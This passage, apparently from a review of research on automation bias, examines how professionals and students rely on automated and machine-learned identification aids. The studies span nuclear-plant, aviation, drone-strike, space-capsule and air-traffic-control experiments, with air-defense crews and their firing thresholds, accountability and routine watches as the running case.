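These rows don't support a dependable rule about professionals. Even the routine benefit of automation, which few dispute, appears in only two of the six. The column that matters most for automation bias is nearly empty. Among the four pooled experiments with non-students, only the one with air traffic controllers has a result for the main task after a failure, and its result of 0 may only reflect the experiment's small size.

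### Was it a test of the aid?

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues made five objections to the nuclear experiment. The most important is that a plant valve failed, while the procedure system meant to help the crew kept working. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the procedure system itself to recommend a wrong step, leave out something critical or stop working. A good aid might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and a more automated one might help more.

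When an air defense launcher jams, a computer that works properly may help the crew get round the problem. But a computer that labels a returning friendly jet hostile misleads the crew about what the problem is. The nuclear experiment resembles the case of the jammed launcher. On this account of it, the aid gave the crews no wrong advice, so they had no chance to make a commission error.

Jamieson and Skraaning's classification also seems to have shifted. In 2018 they listed the crews' performance as routine and gave no result for performance after a failure. Wickens and colleagues quote the 2019 article as saying that the study had no measure of routine performance. They object to this too, because the predicted trade-off is between routine work and failures. If this is the same experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning found it hard to say whether the stuck valve counted as routine work or a failure.

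The finding on situation awareness has a different weakness. The questionnaire measured whether operators knew which plant readings were important. Wickens and colleagues reply that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Similarly, an air-defense operator can know that altitude helps distinguish airliners from attackers without noticing that a particular track is climbing.

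Wickens and colleagues also doubt that eight crews were enough to show that automation had no effect. Comparing two versions across eight crews gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of that difference across crews. If the change in response time had a standard deviation of 60 seconds across crews, for example, the more automated version would have to slow them by about 70 seconds on average for the experiment to have that chance of detecting it. A smaller delay could easily go undetected and still be long enough to matter in air defense.

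Operators did report more trouble staying in touch with the process as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these self-ratings little weight because performance had not changed. Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserved more weight because they addressed the disputed issue most directly. The ratings are a reason to doubt that the automation was harmless, but operators who feel out of touch may still handle a failure well.

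In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their conclusion. They are right that a designer cannot use the pooled experiments to predict how much damage a more automated aid will do when professionals use it, but they have not shown that it will do none, because the aid did not fail in their best experiment. Wickens and colleagues have defended the effect against that experiment but have not produced a better one, and they call the effect's application to real work an open issue.

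The dispute is only about whether the harm from an aid's failure grows with the degree of automation. Mosier's pilots had already shown that trained people make commission and omission errors in a demanding task. An air-defense crew could be prone to both kinds of error even if no mode of its system were worse than another.

### Degrees and failures outside the laboratory

Jamieson and Skraaning's second objection is that a complex system may not have a single degree of automation, and the argument about valves does not affect this objection. When they tried to rank six nuclear scenarios from a 1998 experiment by how much the automation had done, different reasonable formulas gave different orders, and almost any classification was possible. They also cite a US aviation working group, which found that several airlines had given up fixed levels of automation because pilots switch the autopilot,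 autothrottle and other functions on and off in many combinations.

Air defense has the same difficulty. Moving Patriot from automatic to semi-automatic mode lowers its level of automation on Sheridan's scale, but the crew may still depend on the computer for the track, the label and the ranking of threats. A crew that approves whatever the screen recommends would gain little from the change. Laboratory comparisons between information aids and decision aids are therefore most useful when designers apply them to one step at a time, for example to decide whether the display should show a label or only the evidence for it.

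Automation failure is also hard to define. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have used the term too narrowly or too broadly, and they review three aviation safety events that do not fit the narrow sense. An automatic system can work as designed and still act on a false sensor reading. In air defense, for example, software can correctly apply its rules to a missing transponder reply and still produce a wrong label. An experiment in which the aid goes silent or gives a random wrong answer leaves out the misleading input, which the operator may also see on the display and take as confirmation.

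Studies of complex work often report the benefits of automation without testing for automation bias. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that as automation increased in a complex control task, perceived workload fell during both normal and disrupted phases. Performance also varied least between people at the highest level of automation. These are good reasons to automate, but a task can be disrupted while the aid remains perfectly accurate, so the findings provide little evidence of how people respond when the aid is wrong.

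### Army aviators with four tasks at once

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) of the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested 17 active-duty Army aviators in a plain simulator, whereas the nuclear study tested its professionals in a realistic one. The aviators had flown almost 2,200 hours on average. With a joystick in one hand and a mouse in the other, each aviator tracked a target, watched system gauges, handled communications and managed resources at the same time, in four trials of about five minutes.

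Automation was available for every task. Aviators could switch it on whenever they liked ("delegation") or in response to a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped ("compliance"). The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. Ranes and colleagues created the difference by changing how quickly it responded and how closely it kept to its targets. The 70% version was therefore slower and less precise, but it never gave aviators a confident wrong answer that the other instruments contradicted.

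Aviators scored about one point higher for each additional 10% of the time they used the automation. They used it no more when it was 90% reliable than when it was 70% reliable. The cadets and the French aircrew had given weight to what the experimenters told them about an adviser's quality, but this result does not show that people respond only to such descriptions and ignore reliability itself. If the aviators had to judge reliability from experience, five minutes gave them little evidence. An aid that is right 90% of the time will be right on eight or fewer of ten separate occasions about one time in four. Ranes and colleagues suggest another explanation, that both versions were good enough to be worth using.

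Aviators who were generally inclined to trust automation also reported more trust after the trials, but neither measure was related to how much they used it. Delegation varied widely by task, from 59 of 68 trials for resource management and 51 for tracking to 25 for communications and 24 for gauge monitoring. Aviators were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high, with an average workload rating of 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not.

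This result fits the laboratory finding that people rely more on automation when they are busy, and extends it to experienced military aviators. It does not show that they relied on it too much, because accepting help with a task that is going badly is usually sensible. Accepting such help is also different from accepting a computer's claim that an aircraft is hostile. An army that wants to know which operators will rely on a system should still watch them use it, because a questionnaire about trust would not have helped predict reliance here.

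Using the automation did not lower the aviators' workload ratings either. Ranes and colleagues take this as a sign that the aviators kept monitoring the automation rather than becoming complacent. The ratings are not enough to show this, since a person can feel busy while looking at the wrong thing. The researchers recorded eye movements, which could show whether the aviators looked at what the automation was doing, but left them out of the analysis. With 17 participants, the researchers could also have missed moderate effects of reliability or trust.

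### Aids that learn from examples

The automation in these simulators had fixed procedures or scripted behavior, and a rule-based identification aid is similar. It might raise its estimate that a track is hostile if the track doesn't reply to IFF, is outside an air corridor, or is diving. Crews can learn these rules and work out when they will give wrong answers. A machine-learned aid instead derives its combination of features from many examples. It may label two tracks differently even though they look alike to an operator, and retraining may fix some of its errors and introduce others.

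Crews have time to check only some of the labels, so an aid is easier to supervise if they can recognize where it is likely to be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two aids each mislabel 50 of 1,000 tracks. The rule-based aid's errors all fall among 100 tracks that the crew can recognize as having faulty transponders, while the learned aid's errors have no pattern that the crew can see. By carefully checking 100 tracks, a crew could catch all 50 of the rule-based aid's errors but only about five of the learned aid's.

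In one respect, the older experiments represent new learned aids better than rule-based ones. They placed failures at random, and users can learn where a rule-based aid goes wrong but cannot predict a learned aid's errors. The match is imperfect because a learned aid's errors are not truly random. They tend to be more common in situations where it had few training examples, such as when an enemy flies a new kind of drone. A crew that had seen the aid perform well for months in familiar conditions could then meet many errors at once.

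Most recent experiments described as AI studies do not test this. Neither the cadets nor the French aircrew received advice from a learned system, so their choices show only how people respond when they believe an adviser is an AI. The Israeli targeting experiments come closer because they used a replica of a real AI system, but they mainly found that participants were averse to its advice, not that they failed to catch its errors.

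Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that AI aids often automate decisions they were meant to support, which can turn the decision-maker into a passive supervisor. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it applies well to identification. A designer may regard "hostile, 93%" as information, but to an operator with a minute to spare and ten other tracks, it is a finished judgment, closer to Rovira's decision aids than to her information aid.

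Explanations are the usual remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that showing operators what the automation was doing helped when it controlled individual components, but the benefit did not reappear in their third experiment, where it carried out the steps of a procedure. Explanations also made the Israeli personnel less averse to the AI's advice, which helps only when the advice is right. A crew needs help telling right labels from wrong ones, and an explanation that makes every label more convincing could increase commission errors.

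The basic errors probably extend to machine-learned aids. An operator who accepts a label without checking the track's course makes the same mistake whether the label came from written rules or a trained network. Experience with older systems is less likely to carry over, because much of its value lies in knowing when to distrust the system. An operator who has learned when Patriot or a ship's combat system errs would have to learn this again for a machine-learned aid, and perhaps after each retraining.

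## Do lethal stakes and accountability make operators check more?

Unlike a student's error in the laboratory, an air-defense operator's mistake may kill the operator or other people, or lead to an inquiry where the operator has to explain it. These pressures can occur separately, as when a missile crew far behind the front is fairly safe but its decisions endanger pilots and the people it protects. Experiments cannot ethically put participants in mortal danger, so researchers have used substitutes for it, and the results depend on what participants believed they could lose.

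### Danger to the operator

Researchers at Humboldt University in Berlin used virtual reality to make people feel that an error could hurt them. Each of 65 participants stood in a small virtual capsule beside a tall mast and had to walk across a ramp to reset part of the mast. Some atmospheric conditions would damage the ramp, but participants could diagnose the condition from four instrument readings and choose a coating to protect it. If they chose the wrong coating, the ramp cracked, and anyone who didn't get back in time had a simulated fall lasting a second and a half. The ramp was half a meter above the ground in some blocks of trials and 70 meters up in others.

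One group had an information aid that narrowed down the possible conditions, and the other had a decision aid that named the condition and the coating. Both aids were always right, but the researchers told participants only that the aids were very reliable and asked them to verify the diagnosis every time.

People with the information aid needed the readings to finish the task, so they checked about as much at either height. People with the decision aid could skip the readings. They checked more at 70 meters than near the ground, taking about 43 seconds per trial instead of 39, and their checking declined less over the session. They still checked less than the information-aid group, by 0.94 standard deviations near the ground and 0.69 at 70 meters, so the danger removed only about a quarter of the gap.

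The experiment probably understates how much people relied on the aid, because the researchers excluded three participants who never verified it. Since the aid never failed, the experiment measured how much people checked but not how many errors they would have made if it had.

Participants also had no deadline and were safe while they stood in the capsule, so checking could only reduce their risk. An air-defense operator who waits to check a track may give a missile time to hit. The result therefore applies better to a crew with several minutes to identify an aircraft than to one facing a ballistic missile.

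### Danger to other people

In most experiments on risk, the people in danger are imaginary. Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, asked 40 people from an air base, 40% of them military, to choose routes for a military convoy. A human adviser recommended a route, while an automated map showed route information. When the convoy was more exposed to attack, participants followed the human less, which suggests that they relied more on the map. Their stated intentions to rely on one or the other did not differ.

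In the high-risk scenario, the human adviser gave no reasons and always recommended a route that conflicted with the record of past attacks. The map was the only evidence participants could inspect, so it was sensible to side with it, and danger may not have made them trust the machine more.

For *In Automation We Trust?* (2016), Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn gave the convoy task to 126 students, whose average age was 19. Each student chose once among three routes. The map favored one route, an intelligence officer recommended another in a 30-second video, and neither supported the third. *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, by Pearson, Welk and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiment and reports no significant difference in how often students followed the map and the officer.

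Students who thought the situation riskier said they trusted the officer more. But Pearson and his colleagues did not vary the risk. They asked students to rate it after the students had made their choice, so some might have rated it higher because the officer had persuaded them of the danger.

Marchand and colleagues suggest that age and professional experience explain why the two experiments disagree, since Lyons and Stokes's participants were 36 on average. *Leading the Convoy* gives some reason to doubt this, because it compares the student sample with 29 special operations members, whose average age was 38. If age and military experience made people favor automation, the special operations members should have followed the map more often than the students. They followed it somewhat less often, though the difference could be due to chance, and significantly more of them chose the route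 that neither source recommended.

*Leading the Convoy* also reports that the military group felt less at risk than the students, but this comparison is unreliable. The paper lists the students' average risk score as 4.52 with a standard deviation of 1.79, a spread that is impossible around that average on the five-point question Pearson and his colleagues describe. Both numbers match the students' general trust scores in *In Automation We Trust?*, so somebody probably mislabeled them.

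Perkins, Chancey and Sato each led an experiment that raised the risk for people using an automated aid. The table compares their results with those of the experiments above that varied the risk.

| Experiment | What participants stood to lose | Effect of higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Perkins and colleagues | Nothing real; the story described driving hazards on a route | Less reliance on the aid |
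| Lyons and Stokes | Nothing real; the story described attacks on a convoy | Less reliance on the human adviser |
| Chancey and colleagues | Time, through a longer session without extra pay | Trust in the aid predicted compliance only when risk was high |
| Sato and colleagues | Time, by having to repeat the experiment | No overall effect; slightly more trust under high workload |
| Virtual-reality ramp | A simulated fall from 70 meters | More checking of the decision aid |

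The conflict is smaller than it appears, because someone who relies less on one of two advisers usually has to rely more on the other, while someone with a single aid can rely less on it by checking. When risk is higher, people seem to favor evidence they can inspect for themselves, which may be a map in one task and an instrument reading in another. That is encouraging for air defense if the console makes a track's height, course and IFF history easy to see.

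### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) went furthest in asking participants to imagine deadly consequences. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, they framed the task as drone warfare and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. According to *Study*, a news article from the researchers' university, UC Merced, they showed participants pictures of civilians and of the damage after a drone strike, and urged them to treat the simulation as real.

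In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could change the answer and then chose whether to fire a missile. Participants were never told whether their answers were correct.

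When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answers 58% of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67% in the second (423 participants). In the first experiment, 72% of initial answers were correct, but only 54% of final answers were correct when the robot had disagreed. If participants were initially just as accurate on those trials, they must have abandoned about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They retained some ability to tell good advice from bad, but their accuracy fell because far more of their initial answers were correct than wrong.

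These rates are far higher than the cadets' rate of following wrong advice, even though the cadets had nothing at stake. The difference in tasks probably matters more than the difference in stakes. The cadets could look at the aircraft again after hearing the advice, whereas Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol that had vanished. These participants rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Those beliefs gave them good reason to change their answers. The beliefs were wrong, but participants had no evidence that would have shown this.

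Holbrook and colleagues also gave everyone the same warnings about civilian deaths. Without a low-stakes group for comparison, they couldn't tell whether the stakes made people more careful. Their results do show that vivid but imaginary stakes don't stop people who are unsure from following a bad adviser.

The stakes may have affected which mistakes participants preferred. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to simulate killing. This reluctance put them at no risk in the drone task, because no enemy could attack them if they held fire.

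*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical military decisions, found more skepticism. Participants doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none of those advised by a robot reported following it blindly. Few people would admit to that, so their accounts are weak evidence of what they would do. The kind of advice also matters, since a person may reject a robot's opinion on whether killing is right but accept its claim that an aircraft is hostile, which looks like a question of fact that a computer should answer well.

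### How sure must a crew be before it fires?

High stakes can make it reasonable to act on a doubtful label. Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile given everything the crew knows. Let L1 be the loss from hitting a friend and L2 the loss from letting an attacker through. The expected loss from firing is (1 − *p*) × L1, and the expected loss from holding fire is *p* × L2. Firing therefore has the lower expected loss when

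*p* > L1 / (L1 + L2)

Suppose a friendly jet carries two people and an attacker would kill 300. Firing then minimizes expected deaths if the chance that the aircraft is hostile is above 2/302, or about 0.7%. By this count of lives, a crew that was 99% sure the aircraft was friendly should still fire.

If the track might instead be an airliner with 300 people aboard, the threshold rises to 50%. L2 should include only the deaths that firing would prevent, so if other defenses would stop nine attackers in ten, L2 falls to 30 and the threshold for the two-seat jet rises to about 6%.

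No military could apply the 0.7% threshold for long. A crew that fired on every track just at the threshold would shoot down about 150 friendly aircraft for each attacker it stopped, and friendly pilots would refuse to fly near it. The loss from shooting down a friendly aircraft therefore has to include more than the lives aboard. But even if commanders valued a friendly jet at 100 lives, the threshold would be only 25%, so firing on a track that was probably friendly could still be justified.

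A low threshold for firing also changes which checks are worth making. If a "hostile" label is right 95% of the time and the losses are still 2 and 300 lives, as in the original example, the crew should hold fire only on evidence at least 2,850 times as likely to come from a friend as from an attacker. A valid coded IFF reply might be that strong, but an aircraft's presence in a corridor that friendly aircraft use three times as often as hostile ones is far too weak.

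Even a perfect check may take too long. If firing at once would stop an attacker for certain, and waiting to check would raise its chance of getting through by *d*, then checking first is better when

*d* < (1 − *p*) × L1 / (*p* × L2)

If the probability that the track is hostile is 5%, the crew can accept a delay that raises the attacker's chance of success by up to about 13 percentage points. At 95%, it can accept an increase of only 0.035 points. A crew that trusts a "hostile" label therefore has little reason to check it if the delay would noticeably reduce the chance of stopping an attack.

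When an aircraft is still too far away to threaten anyone, though, checking may add no risk. So a decision to fire on weak evidence is a poor sign of automation bias. A better sign is that the crew skipped a useful check it had time to make.

### Having to answer for the decision

Accountability is easier to reproduce in a laboratory than danger, because an experimenter can require participants to justify what they did. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported an experiment on whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. Both gave them a reason to catch the aid's mistakes. Accountability for something else, such as responding quickly, could easily increase these errors.

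Wilkins cites that experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that little research exists on accountability in work with automation. One of the few other experiments used a task closer to air defense. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors than those with the better aid, but only when they were not held accountable. Accountable students may have compensated for the worse aid by checking more, but with so few participants, the absence of a difference is not strong evidence that they compensated fully.

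The findings on accountability are less clear for professionals. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested accountability as a remedy in two populations. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) covers experiments with students and pilots in which people who felt accountable verified more and made fewer errors. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it had no significant effect.

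Pilots may have responded less than students to being told to justify their decisions because they were already accountable to an airline and a regulator, while students normally answer to nobody. Air-defense crews are more like the pilots in this respect, so threatening them with more punishment will probably have less effect than the student results suggest.

Changing what crews are held accountable for may work better. An army can judge operators by outcomes, such as whether they hit a friendly aircraft, or by process, such as whether they checked the track's height and tried to contact the aircraft. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, accountability for outcomes improved accuracy more than accountability for process. But those forecasters could be judged on many forecasts. An air-defense crew may never fire in combat, and if it does, one outcome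 would be weak evidence of how well it usually decides. A commander can, however, review how the crew handles routine tracks every day.

### Blame for firing and for holding fire

Experimenters usually hold people accountable for accuracy, but a combat crew may be blamed whether it fires or not. In 1987, the US frigate *Stark* did not fire on an approaching Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles then killed 37 of the ship's sailors. The Navy reprimanded the captain. A crew that fires on a friendly aircraft may also face discipline. If a crew kills civilians, the law of war is relevant too. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Feasibility depends on the time available, so the law does not require the same checks for an incoming missile as for a slow aircraft at long range.

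The blame operators expect can change their firing threshold even when the number of lives at risk stays the same. If they expected equal blame for hitting a friend and for letting an attacker through, their threshold would be 50%, even where a count of lives gives 0.7%. They would then hold fire more often than the people they protect would want. If they expected little sympathy for letting an attacker through, they would fire too readily.

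The computer's label can also affect how much blame operators expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inquiry would halve the blame for mistakes made by following the label and double it for mistakes made by going against it. An operator's personal threshold would then be 0.5/(0.5 + 2), or 20%, when the label was "hostile" and 80% when it was "friend". The operator would treat two tracks differently if their labels differed, even if each had a 50% probability of being hostile, because following the label would be easier to defend. Accountability would therefore have increased the operator's reliance on the label.

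The label may also weaken the feeling of responsibility. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that accountability could erode if computer systems reduce users' sense of moral agency. This fits Skitka's finding that students who felt they could off-load responsibility onto the aid made more commission errors. But an operator who expects the computer to be blamed may be mistaken. Managers and others who judge a decision from outside may overestimate what the user contributed and blame the user for an error, even when trusting the system was the right choice.

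An army that wants accountability to encourage checking would therefore have to protect operators who checked a label, had good reason to doubt it and went against it, even if the label turned out to be right. It would also have to protect those who fired on friendly forces because they had no time to check. Otherwise, the safest course for an operator's career may be to follow the recommendation on the screen.

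### What fear and time pressure do to attention

Fear may make an operator less able to check, even one who badly wants to. In an influential 1959 review, the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook argued that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues people use. At first this can improve performance, because people ignore irrelevant cues. With more arousal they begin to miss relevant ones too.

Gershon Weltman and colleagues demonstrated the narrowing in 1971 by making novices believe they were in danger. The novices sat in a pressure chamber that they thought was simulating a 60-foot dive. The pressure stayed the same, but their heart rates and anxiety rose. They did as well as people outside the chamber on a visual task in front of them, but noticed fewer lights at the edge of their vision.

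A frightened operator at an air-defense console may miss the cue that contradicts a label, because the label sits on the track itself while the height and the IFF history may be in a separate window. Fear could also make an operator study an apparently hostile track more closely and catch a wrong label, but fail to notice another aircraft that the computer had not flagged. This would mean fewer commission errors but more omission errors. No experiment described here tested that combination, and Holbrook and colleagues concede that their task was not particularly stressful.

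Time pressure limits checking even for a calm operator. If it takes 15 seconds to compare a label with the track's height, course and IFF history, an operator can check four tracks a minute. If eight tracks need a decision in that minute, half will go unchecked however much is at stake. In the virtual-reality experiment, people in greater danger spent more time checking because they had no time limit. Combat crews have the same reason to check but often lack the time, so the best way to use their motivation is to put the contrary evidence next to the label, where they can see both at a glance.

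## What do months of routine watches change?

Before facing the fear and time pressure of an engagement, an operator may have spent months on watches in which the computer was nearly always right and nobody attacked. The operator could learn to check the computer less during those months, which would make laboratory estimates of automation bias too low for combat. But the estimates could be too high if the operator also learns where the system goes wrong.

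*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two feedback loops. Each time an aid is right, the operator trusts it a little more and puts less effort into checking. Skipping a check causes no harm while the aid stays right, so the habit grows. When the operator sees the aid fail, trust drops and checking increases. A single failure has a much stronger effect than a single correct answer, but a good aid is right far more often than it fails. How much an operator checks therefore depends on how many failures the operator sees.

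### Steady and varying automation

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a computer flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For the others, the share switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

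After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. Parasuraman and Manzey's review puts the detection rates at 33% and 82%, respectively. Time with the automation impaired detection only when other tasks competed for attention. People who only had to monitor caught failures very efficiently under either pattern.

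*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri et al., 1992) gives more detail on an early version of the experiment, with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block had sixteen malfunctions, and the automation missed either two or seven. People whose automation always missed seven were no better at catching its failures than those whose automation always missed two. With so few participants, the experiment could have failed to detect a real difference, but the result suggests that a constant failure rate can reduce checking even when the automation is plainly poor.

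The researchers then switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with constant automation began to catch more malfunctions but still caught fewer than the other group, so the habit they had formed with it partly persisted.

Even with the most reliable automation in that experiment, users had a failure to catch about every five minutes. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made failures much rarer, with only one in a 30-minute session. People who had other tasks missed it more often than people who only monitored, and a failure was harder to catch late in the session than early. This design is closer to a real watch, although one failure every half hour would still be unusually frequent for a real system.

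### The first wrong diagnosis

Manzey and his colleagues studied the first-failure effect in a more demanding task, supervising the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. Their participants were 56 engineering students who trained for four and a half hours and passed a test before the experiment. When an alarm sounded, 42 of them received a diagnosis from an automated aid, which they could verify by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and graphs. The other 14 had to diagnose the fault themselves. The experimenters told students with the aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses.

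The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults over two hours and then misdiagnosed the next one. Eighteen of the 42 students who used it (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 without an aid failed to identify the same fault. Some versions of the aid only named the fault, and others also recommended or carried out the response. The number of students who accepted the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between versions, though each version had only 14 users.

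Throughout the two hours, these students kept opening about 93% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. The readings they stopped opening were mostly useful but unnecessary. Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to reject it. The students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it went through the readings at their normal pace.

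A second experiment varied how long people had used the aid and whether they had seen it fail. Four groups of 22 new students used the version that also carried out the repair. The aid gave either five correct diagnoses in half an hour or 20 in two hours, then a wrong one. Half the students had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

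| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |

Seeing one failure reduced the overall error rate from 20% to 5%, which is a large effect but a difference of only seven people. Students who saw the early failure said they trusted the aid much less, and they needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their initial trust. They did not check less as their trust returned. Over the two hours, they opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who had not seen a failure.

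The columns of the table give less support to the idea that long error-free use makes people worse. Students who had received 20 correct diagnoses made no more errors than those who had received five. Among students with no earlier failure, the group that had received 20 made fewer errors, though the difference was not statistically significant. Practice at diagnosing faults may have offset any growth in complacency. Both numbers may also be too small to matter, since an operator may see 20 correct labels in a single morning. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that these effects usually develop over months and years in real work, whereas their experiment had to compress them into hours.

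The researchers also stopped the simulation immediately after the last decision and asked students what they had seen. Of the 11 who had followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, six had skipped a necessary check. The other five had made every check, but only one could correctly report what the readings showed. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the diagnosis, but the flow had been much lower. The professional pilots in Mosier's study had similarly remembered cues that would have supported their automation but were never there.

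An army can require operators to check every label, and a console can record that they opened the right window. But over a long series of watches, an operator may open the same window a thousand times, and the record would not show whether they still took in what it displayed.

### A crew learns about the failures it has seen

Experience of one kind of failure may not protect people from another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people operate a similar simulation. During training, some saw the aid miss faults, while the others only heard that it might fail. Those who had seen it miss faults watched more carefully for faults it did not announce and made fewer omission errors. But they checked its diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and they made just as many commission errors. According to Manzey and colleagues, 75% of participants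 followed a wrong diagnosis.

Manzey and colleagues also summarize another experiment from the same laboratory, in which the failures in training did make people check diagnoses more thoroughly. People seem to become more careful mainly about the kind of failure they have experienced. An air-defense crew whose radar once missed a drone may therefore search harder for unreported drones but continue to accept the computer's labels. To reduce both kinds of error, trainers would have to include wrong labels as well as missing tracks. They would also have to make the failures hard to anticipate, which was difficult in Patriot units whose training consisted largely of rehearsed drills.

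A warning is a weak substitute for experiencing the aid's errors in training. The students in both of Manzey's experiments knew from a warning that the aid could be wrong and had instructions to verify it. An operator who has only read about a fault in a manual is in much the same position as those students. Approving a wrong label in a simulator would give the operator a reason to remember the fault.

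### One error in twenty watches

Automation errors can be much rarer on a routine watch than in a laboratory session. Suppose, using invented figures, that a laboratory participant makes 200 decisions with an aid that is wrong 10% of the time. The participant meets about 20 errors, perhaps in an hour. Now suppose an air-defense operator sees 50 tracks per watch and the computer mislabels one in 1,000. The operator meets one error every 20 watches on average, but may meet none in that time. If errors occur independently, the chance of that is about 37%.

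The operator also has to find out that the label was wrong. In the Berlin simulation, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so students learned of the aid's error whether or not they had checked its diagnosis. Air defense seldom gives such clear feedback. If the computer labels a friendly jet hostile and nobody fires, the jet flies home, and an operator who never looked at its course may never know. Let *N* be the number of tracks per watch, *e* the share that the computer mislabels and *c* the share that the operator checks. If every check is accurate and nobody else points out errors, then

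average number of watches between discovered errors = 1 / (*N* × *e* × *c*)

An operator who checks every track discovers an error about every 20 watches. On the same system, an operator who checks a tenth of the tracks discovers one about every 200 watches, which is more than six months at one watch a day. The second operator therefore sees less of the evidence that would justify checking more, and has good reason, from experience, to think the system is ten times as reliable as it appears to the first.

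Laboratory averages may also understate the risk at the decision that matters most, an operator's first wrong recommendation. Suppose people follow the first wrong recommendation 20% of the time and each later one 5% of the time, roughly as in Manzey's second experiment. Over 20 errors, their average would be just under 6%. An air-defense operator who has never seen a wrong label would have a 20% chance of following the first one. If the memory of an earlier failure fades over several months, an experienced operator's risk might be close to 20% again. In Manzey's experiment, the memory affected checking for two hours, which is little evidence of whether it would last until the next deployment.

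Studies of visual search give another reason to expect more misses on real watches. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Wolfe and other colleagues later found that newly trained airport screeners also missed more targets when they were rare. However, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer, so some of the original misses were probably hasty key presses.

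The results of the search experiments are more relevant to omission errors than to commission errors. An operator who has watched harmless traffic for months may give too little attention to an attacker that the computer has not flagged. A "hostile" label is unusual on a quiet watch, so it may attract a closer look. The experiments did not test how people respond when a computer indicates that a rare target is present.

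Checking less can also be a sensible response to a reliable system. If one label in 1,000 is wrong and each check takes 15 seconds, an operator will check for a little over four hours, on average, to find one error. That may be a good use of time on a quiet watch, because a wrong "hostile" label could lead to the death of a friendly crew. But operators do the checks far more often than they see any benefit. An army that wants the checks to continue would do better to limit them to labels that could lead to an engagement, which operators seldom see in peacetime.

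### Air traffic controllers and false alarms

Experience could also make operators trust a system less, because people who use it every day learn its faults. If it raises many false alarms, they may start to ignore the true ones as well. This "cry wolf" effect is a form of algorithm aversion.

Air traffic control provides a test of this in real work. Controllers receive a conflict alert when the computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) note that the cry-wolf effect has been partly blamed for some aircraft collisions. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper on the same research, they examined radar data surrounding 497 alerts at five facilities. They worked out whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft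 then changed course, and how quickly the controller responded.

About 47% of the alerts were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore true alerts more often or respond to them more slowly. Their aircraft also did not come too close together more often. Controllers had often begun to deal with a conflict before the alert sounded.

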